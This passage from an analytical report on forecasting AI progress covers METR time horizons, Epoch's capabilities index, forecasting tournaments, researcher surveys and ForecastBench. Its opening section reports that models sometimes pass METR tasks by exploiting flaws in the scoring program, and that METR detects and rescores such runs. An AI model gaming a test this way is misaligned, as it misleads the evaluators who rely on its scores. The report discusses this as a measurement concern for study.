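A few tasks can have a large effect on the horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, calculates that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each gain of about six percentage points in its overall score on METR's tasks. If all 228 tasks counted equally, six points would be about 14 tasks.

This makes the treatment of cheating important. A model sometimes passes a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. By Lewis's figures, counting cheating runs as successes would double the horizon of a model that got six points of its score by cheating. Faulty tasks can have a similar effect. For the January 2026 update, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions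 were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on.

A model could also improve and get a shorter horizon because of how the curve is fitted. Lewis found that changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every short task it had failed would lower its horizon by about 25%. A perfect record on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

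Critics have focused more on the human times. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these times come from a very small and biased sample of people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the times matter. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

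The doubling time is steadier because a consistent error affects every model alike. If every task really takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. But the forecast date for reaching a given horizon would still shift. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half months with an 89-day doubling time and five months with a 131-day doubling time.

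One kind of error could change the growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would seem shorter than they should, and recent progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The choice of tasks also matters more than the human times did in these tests. METR's new tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

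### Epoch's index and the faster trend since 2024

The research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmarks in a different way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k, then finds the values that best fit all the scores:

score = σ(k(C − D))

The slope k measures how sharply a benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If k is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can continue after the old benchmark becomes too easy. Epoch then rescales the units so that GPT-5 scores about 150.

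*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. At that rate, the best score would have risen from 150 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167. The last nine months of this period came after Epoch's estimate, so this comparison is a better test than the 89-day forecast for Claude Opus 4.6. But Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive, which can shift older scores slightly.

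METR's horizons also grew faster from about 2024. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason step by step before answering, late that year, and developers began to put much more compute into reinforcement learning. These changes are a plausible cause of the faster trend, which appears in two measures.

The faster trend may not extend to all kinds of tasks. Epoch AI found it on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check answers. It found no speedup on a fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2. But that benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speedup might not be visible.

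### Is the acceleration real?

Lewis argues that progress on both measures may have sped up because of how researchers built them. About a quarter of METR's tasks, the easiest ones, are single short actions, and most of the others are longer projects. As with the ten-step problem in the previous section, a small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly raise success on a whole project. Steady improvement would therefore produce faster gains once models could reliably do the short actions. Their scores did start rising faster at about that point.

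Something similar could have happened to Epoch's index. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the new reasoning models. Lewis found that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If this shift did affect the index, the two measures may agree because researchers changed both sets of tests in the same way.

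The evidence for this is far from conclusive, as Lewis says. Epoch's formula already gives each benchmark its own slope, so sharper benchmarks alone shouldn't create an acceleration. For Lewis's explanation to hold, the newer tests must also favour reasoning models, or the formula must fit some benchmarks badly. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 fits this explanation, but it could equally reflect a real acceleration limited to programming and mathematics, or too little data.

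Another possible distortion comes from measuring difficulty in minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. This could explain some of the fast growth in 2024, but not the next year's rise from one hour to about 12, which was entirely above that range.

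The two measures therefore support each other less than they seem to. The best-supported view is that progress sped up on programming and mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check, though the size of the speedup depends on the tests used. There is much less evidence that AI progress as a whole sped up.

This dispute matters less if the goal is only to predict METR's horizon or Epoch's index. Whichever side is right, the recent rate is the better predictor as long as the tests stay the same. But if the acceleration came from moving to a new kind of task, the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has just added could change the rate again, in either direction.

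The choice of scale matters more for claims about the size of an advance, because neither METR's time horizon nor Epoch's index has natural units. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes after METR's correction, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to minutes, the step between them would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 1.3 doublings. Epoch's index avoids this absurd result, but the spacing between its scores depends on the choice of S-shaped curve. Forecasting a score on a particular test is therefore safer than forecasting how many times better AI will be.

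### Beyond a year

Small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. After one year, the horizon is 2.2 times as long at the faster rate as at the slower one. The ratio is almost 5 after two years and about 11 after three.

Forecasts of when models will reach a given time horizon are less sensitive to the growth rate. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, models would reach 167 hours in March 2027 at the faster rate and in October 2027 at the slower one. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of several about the horizon on a given day may be wrong by only months about when models reach that horizon.

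But this range assumes a constant rate, and the rate may be rising at some companies. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

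This would make a constant rate too low if other developers show the same pattern. However, the frontier score on Epoch's public index stayed close to its earlier trend through September 2026. Both results can be right because the public index tracks the best released model from any developer, while METR's figure tracks one company's models, including unreleased ones. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

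The unreleased models also affected the estimate. Anthropic's earlier figure, which excluded the newest of them, was a 1.7-fold acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. A single jump and a lasting change imply very different forecasts for 2027, and a forecaster who sees only released models may be unable to distinguish them until more models come out.

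## How accurate have experts, superforecasters and surveys been about AI?

Most groups have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks since 2021, even though people can consider factors that a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method or a benchmark that developers have started to target. Superforecasters, who earned the name through outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, have often predicted less progress than AI specialists. People who follow AI closely have made much more accurate forecasts a year ahead, and a few forecasters have overestimated progress.

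### The first tournaments, 2018 to 2023

In 2018–19 Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, ran a tournament with the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, report 2,700 predictions on 100 questions and an interim Brier score of 0.146, with many questions still open. That is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But if about 18% of the events happened, answering 18% every time would score 0.148, so the forecasts would show almost no skill.

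In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for each score. For June 2022 they predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the best system reached 50.3%. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MMLU result also fell far outside the predicted range.

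Most of the error in the MATH forecast came from one system, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50% around the time of the deadline. If Minerva had come out a few weeks later, the record at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. A score on a fixed date depends heavily on when a few leading models come out, which outsiders rarely know.

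Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. One forecaster, commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have covered the MMLU result. He thought the MATH result would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read his post. Their range included the MATH result, but they again missed badly on MMLU.

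Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, but Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters could have corrected that part of the error with public information. Other relevant information was private, and one participant said he skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

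Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecast. He had correctly expected larger models to raise scores, but forgot that developers would also train them on more data. He had expected only some of the improvements he listed for MATH to happen, but nearly all of them did. A forecast can be close partly because errors like these cancel out.

How accurate a forecast appears can depend as much on the question's rules as on the forecast itself. Shortly after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, nearly 15 points above the official result. Steinhardt's questions excluded calculators, so this score would not have counted, but some readers of the Metaculus version thought it should.

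### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts between June and October 2022. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

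| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but how much better depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the four results together were about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If one development caused all four, they count as a single result, and the ratio is only between two and four.

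At least some of the superforecasters' error came from overlooking public news. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50% or was about to. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time in the first stage, and that the experts may simply have heard about Minerva sooner.

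The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The two groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as predicting no change.

The climate questions help explain why experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but not overall. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected about twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. In each field, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate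 on climate. The AI experts' lead may therefore reflect optimism about their own field as well as better knowledge.

The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100, were all close to zero. The tournament's organisers had hoped to find that accurate forecasters shared a view of these risks.

These results are weak evidence that short-term skill is irrelevant to long-term questions. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so they did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Still, nobody can use the results to show that the superforecasters' views on AI risk are wrong, or that the experts' are right. A sharper test will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI)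 exists, and experts gave 9%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its best-known question is when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nobody can check the answers yet, but how they change from one survey to the next shows how researchers respond to evidence.

In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2058. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, asked 296 researchers a similar question in 2019 and got 2060. They also resurveyed 49 people from 2016, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change that large could be chance in such a small group.

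Over the same three years, researchers brought forward their forecasts for some nearer milestones. Their date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. So progress in language models changed what they expected AI to write soon, but not when they expected it to match people at everything.

Sarma and colleagues report that the AI Impacts median for the main date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Most of the change over seven years of surveys happened in that one year.

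The form of the question also changed the answers. Zhang and colleagues asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance after a fixed number of years. The first group's timelines were 57% shorter. A new fact about AI can't explain this gap, so at least one form of the question must have led people to use their information badly.

A few of the milestones can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened. It reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set in mathematics, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem. If the proof holds, which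 could take years to confirm, the median was about 28 years too late.

The median of 2054 may make the forecast look worse than it was, because it puts half of the probability after that year but doesn't show how much lay before 2027. Other forecasts suggest that very little did, though. Even Todd, who expected AI to move faster than most forecasters did, had given a result of this kind only a 7% chance by December 2027.

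### Two forecasts of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and that half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year. The last column gives the predicted gain as a percentage of the actual gain, so 100% means the forecast was exactly right.

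| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Predicted share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

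These forecasts were much more accurate than those in the 2022 tournament, though they covered a shorter period. The median forecast was closer than a forecast of no change would have been on every benchmark, but only slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9.

Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held back scores on SWE-bench Verified, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI later found faulty tests for about 16% of the problems, which makes that explanation more plausible. Some forecasters wrongly assumed that companies would hesitate to publish high Cybench scores because these would draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks.

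The readers did less well at predicting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The readers' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% each time, but three decisions by one company are a very small test.

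People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate over the short term as those who expected them later. The same was true of people with different long-term views in the 2022 tournament.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much more ambitious. It describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and then improve very quickly. Todd cites the project's own estimate that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event due 18 months after publication would happen after 20 to 26.

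This makes *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts so far, but progress has been slower than it predicted. Todd points out that the scenario describes its creators' most likely path, which comes earlier than their median forecast. The grade also covers only the period before the scenario's sharpest acceleration. Someone who accepted the early part but thought AI would never speed up its own development so dramatically would have scored just as well.

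### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in 2025 to follow the same people over several years. It asks them new questions each month and collects their reasons as well as their probabilities. The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, company staff, economists and policy specialists, about 1,400 members of the public, and 60 superforecasters. The superforecasters came either from the top 2% of an earlier tournament on world events or from a company that certifies good forecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

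Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in expert forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between people. When people with the same information disagree, their average learning error can't be zero. If half of them give an event an 80% chance and half give it 30%, the average is at least 0.0625, whatever the best probability is. Some panelists know things that others don't, but company staff and academics gave similar forecasts on average, so inside information probably explains little of the disagreement.

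The panel's clearest miss was on FrontierMath. In 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master the benchmark by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel that August and says he was more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

Lack of public information can't fully explain this, because more than six months earlier the AI Digest's readers had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. However, the two groups may have started from different scores. When the AI Digest opened its survey, the record on FrontierMath was 2%, and OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24% soon afterwards. Someone who distrusted the o3 result would have had good reason to forecast a lower score.

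The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd instead gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025.

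A reader's comment on the institute's post may help reconcile these scores. The reader wrote that GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems (33%). Eight of 15 would be 53%, so Todd's figure may come from another model or another attempt on the same 15 problems. It may also come from a different set, because the benchmark's problems change over time. Neither source shows which explanation is correct.

The median forecast was too low on either figure, but the test is too small to show by how much. A score of 14% is about two problems out of 15. A model that solves a third of such problems on average has a 9% chance of solving eight or more in a set of 15. The question also counts the best score so far, so a lucky result can raise the answer even if models do worse on later sets.

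In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

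Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires a doubling time of about 216 days, which is close to METR's long-run trend of about seven months but much slower than the 131-day doubling time since 2023. The faster rate would have given 5.8 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of 6 hours. METR calculated both trends for horizons at 50% success, so they are only a rough guide here. By then, forecasters had well over a year of evidence for the faster rate.

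The experts' longer forecast is harder to understand. They gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, but even at the slow rate implied by their forecast for 2026, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Forecasters can check for this kind of inconsistency before the outcome is known.

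Specialists who followed the field closely also underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for METR's time horizon at 50% success already seemed clearly too low.

### Did almost everyone underestimate progress?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The evidence supports him on many benchmarks, but the choice of questions makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

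The most important bias comes from scoring forecasts early. If a question asks for the highest score by 31 December 2026, a forecast can be proved too low by October but not too high, because a better model might still come out. Similarly, an event in 2026 proves that a forecast of 2054 was too late, but a forecast of 2035 for something that hasn't happened can't be scored yet. A list of forecasts that have already failed will therefore contain too many underestimates of AI progress. This affects the forecasts about the Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problems, as well as Todd's comparison of the FrontierMath score with forecasts for later years.

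Questions with fixed deadlines that have passed avoid this problem. Hypermind's forecasts on such questions were far too low in 2022 and on MMLU in 2023, and both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on all three benchmarks. But Steinhardt and Metaculus came close in 2023. In the AI Digest's survey, two median forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Underestimates still outnumber overestimates, but forecasters who paid close attention to AI made much smaller errors.

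Forecasts of benchmark scores also have more room to be too low than too high. People design new benchmarks that current models mostly fail, so a forecast of 14% can be too high by at most 14 points but too low by as many as 86. Developers may also work directly on a benchmark once it becomes well known. Nearly all these benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, and AI has progressed fastest on tasks of that kind. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, although most underestimated AI companies' revenue.

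A single acceleration, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, could explain many of the recent misses, including the forecasts that were too low on the Olympiad, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon. If those four errors had a correlation of 0.7, they would count as only about 1.3 independent errors. But reasoning models can't explain the misses in 2022 and 2023, which came from Minerva and GPT-4. The record therefore contains at least two separate surprises, though far fewer surprises than failed forecasts.

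Todd blames his own low forecasts partly on this acceleration. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something between the old rate and the new one. That was reasonable when the evidence covered less than a year, but the same uncertainty is a weaker excuse for the forecasts LEAP's panelists made in 2026.

He also blames his failure to fully account for S-shaped curves, in which steady progress brings larger percentage-point gains as scores rise from a low level.

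Correcting this would not have been enough to forecast FrontierMath scores accurately. At the end of 2025, extending an S-shaped curve through that year's scores to September 2026 would have given a forecast of 55% if the curve started from o3's 24%, or 91% if it started from the previous record of 2%. The actual score was 94%. The choice of starting score affected the forecast more than the formula did.

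Superforecasters, known for their caution about AI, may also be growing less cautious. In LEAP's 2026 survey, they forecast a slightly longer time horizon for the end of the year than experts did, and earlier dates for eight-hour tasks (2028 rather than 2030) and AGI (2047 rather than 2050). Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, though from a lower starting point.

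### Who expected too much?

Company leaders are the clearest example, but nobody has scored them as carefully as the tournament participants. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months. At the slow end, progress would be a third as fast as predicted, a larger error than *AI 2027* made. Many of their statements are also too vague to score. In December 2024, for instance, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, but he gave no test for this.

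Forecasters can also move their dates later while benchmark scores are rising. By 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for general AI had moved from about 50 years away to about five, or roughly 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the first general AI system, but August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

Some movement of this kind is automatic. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, with a median of five years from now. If a year passes without it, the median is still five years away, so the forecast date moves a year later even though the forecaster's view hasn't changed. The date stays the same only if the evidence from that year shortens the median wait by a year.

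The definition of general AI may also explain part of the shift. Some of Metaculus's criteria include robotics, so a model can master mathematics and programming benchmarks without bringing general AI, as Metaculus defines it, much closer. The people answering may have changed too. The published dates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The forecast date for general AI can move later even if forecasters have raised their expectations for every benchmark in this section.

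## Which forecasting methods win when they face the same questions?

On the same questions, averages of several good forecasts usually rank at or near the top, and the gaps between the leading methods are small. On general questions about politics, economics and other news, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. It's unclear whether any of this holds for questions about AI progress, because nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the methods on them.

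The forecasts in the previous section were hard to compare because different groups often answered different questions at different times. In a fair contest, everyone answers the same questions on the same date, before the outcomes happen or while the organisers withhold them. The organisers also compare the entries with a simple baseline. The Fragile Families Challenge met these conditions, with a four-variable regression as its baseline.

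The organisers also have to allow for the number of entrants. If 100 forecasters with no skill each have an independent 2.5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. A winner picked from a large field therefore needs a second test on new questions.

### The M competitions

Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has organised the best-known contests of this kind since the early 1980s. The fourth, M4, held in 2018, used 100,000 series of past figures, mostly from business, economics and population statistics. Teams saw each series up to a certain date and predicted what came next, such as the following six years or 18 months. Makridakis and colleagues compared 61 methods, including their own baselines. The table shows the average error of four of these methods, as a percentage of the midpoint between the forecast and the actual figure.

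| Method in M4 | Average error |
|---|---|
| No change, adjusted for the season | 13.6% |
| Simple average of three exponential smoothing methods | 12.6% |
| Second place: statistical methods, weighted by machine learning | 11.7% |
| First place: exponential smoothing joined to a neural network | 11.4% |

Exponential smoothing is a standard method that gives recent figures more weight than older ones. The winner's error was about 9% lower than that of the simple average, which needed almost no computation. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the simple average, and five of them did worse than a forecast of no change.

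Combining forecasts works when they are wrong about different things. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 40% to one that doesn't, for a Brier score of 0.10. Another gives the same events 50% and 10%, for a score of 0.13. Averaging their forecasts gives 65% and 25%, for a score of about 0.09, which is better than either forecaster's.

In M5, two years later, machine learning won. About 5,500 teams predicted 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. The winner's error was 22% lower than the best baseline's, a version of exponential smoothing, and nearly all the leading teams used the same decision-tree program. Machine learning probably did better because the series were closely related, so a model could learn from thousands of products at once, and because the teams also had data on prices and holidays.

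But only 7.5% of the teams beat the best baseline, and more than half did worse than a forecast of no change. The winner cut the error by about half for total sales across all the stores, but by only about 3% for a single product in a single store, where sales vary much more from day to day.

### The cost of technologies

Forecasts of technology costs are a closer parallel to AI forecasts. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues backtested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of total production, predicted best. Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind.

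Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is total production. If x grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost grew steadily with the forecasting horizon, by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew faster at longer horizons.

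In 2016, Doyne Farmer and François Lafond explained this growth with a simple model, which they tested on 53 technologies. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock with variance σ². A forecaster estimates the constant from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, then:

expected squared error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and is the irreducible error for someone who knows only past costs. The second is learning error, which comes from misjudging the trend and shrinks as the record gets longer. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of σ.

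| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

A longer record hardly improves a forecast one year ahead but helps a lot over ten years. Shocks tended to persist from one year to the next, which made the errors larger than they would have been otherwise. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this persistence, the errors for very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution, so forecasters can use the record of other technologies to decide how wide a forecast's range should be.

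In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared such formulas with expert judgement on the costs of six energy technologies. They made the formula forecasts using only data from before various past dates, then checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer. But every method underestimated progress on almost every technology, missing a sector-wide change that Meng and colleagues attributed partly to government policy.

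### What carries over to AI

These results support starting with a simple trend, averaging several methods and widening the range for forecasts further ahead. But AI forecasters have much less data. Someone in 2026 who thought progress had sped up in 2024 would have only two years of data to estimate the new trend. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, misjudging that trend would add twice as much squared error to a four-year forecast as future shocks would. The formula also assumes the trend stays constant, so it doesn't account for another change of pace.

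AI also lacks a unit as stable as dollars per watt, because researchers keep replacing its benchmarks. M5's winners trained their models on thousands of related time series, but AI has only dozens of widely used benchmarks, and the same few AI models set the records on most of them.

### How ForecastBench works

People, crowds, markets and AI systems can also answer questions without a long series of past figures. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a test that rules out leaked answers by asking only about events that have not happened yet. It releases a new set of questions, now 500, every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates, such as whether protests in Niger will increase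 by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

In the first round in July 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model, and the models did only about as well as members of the public. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that GPT-4.5 had become the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101, compared with the superforecasters' better score of 0.081.

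ForecastBench's human scores still come from the 2024 round, while AI systems keep answering new questions. Because people and AI systems no longer answer the same questions, ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's own. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003. This gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173, which means they beat the market, since lower Brier scores are better.

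### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

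The p-value for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters was 0.41, and for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15. The data therefore can't rule out equal accuracy, but a test with few questions would often fail to do so even if one side were better. The institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

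Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and made few updates, although research has found that teams do better. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that about eight people answered each question, while even the company's simplest paid projects use at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news comes in. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, depend more on looking up data than on judgement.

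Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objection about teams is sound. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median of individual superforecasters from 2024, a lower standard than the best that people can do. That doesn't show that a team would beat the AI systems today, and Metaculus's matches test that better.

ForecastBench's published scores are also hard to compare across dates, because its 0-to-100 scale depends on how well the market has done on all the questions so far. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, found that the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts had not changed, because the market had done worse on the newer questions. Cassi scored 76.6 in August, one point more than the superforecasters.

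### Can anyone beat the market price?

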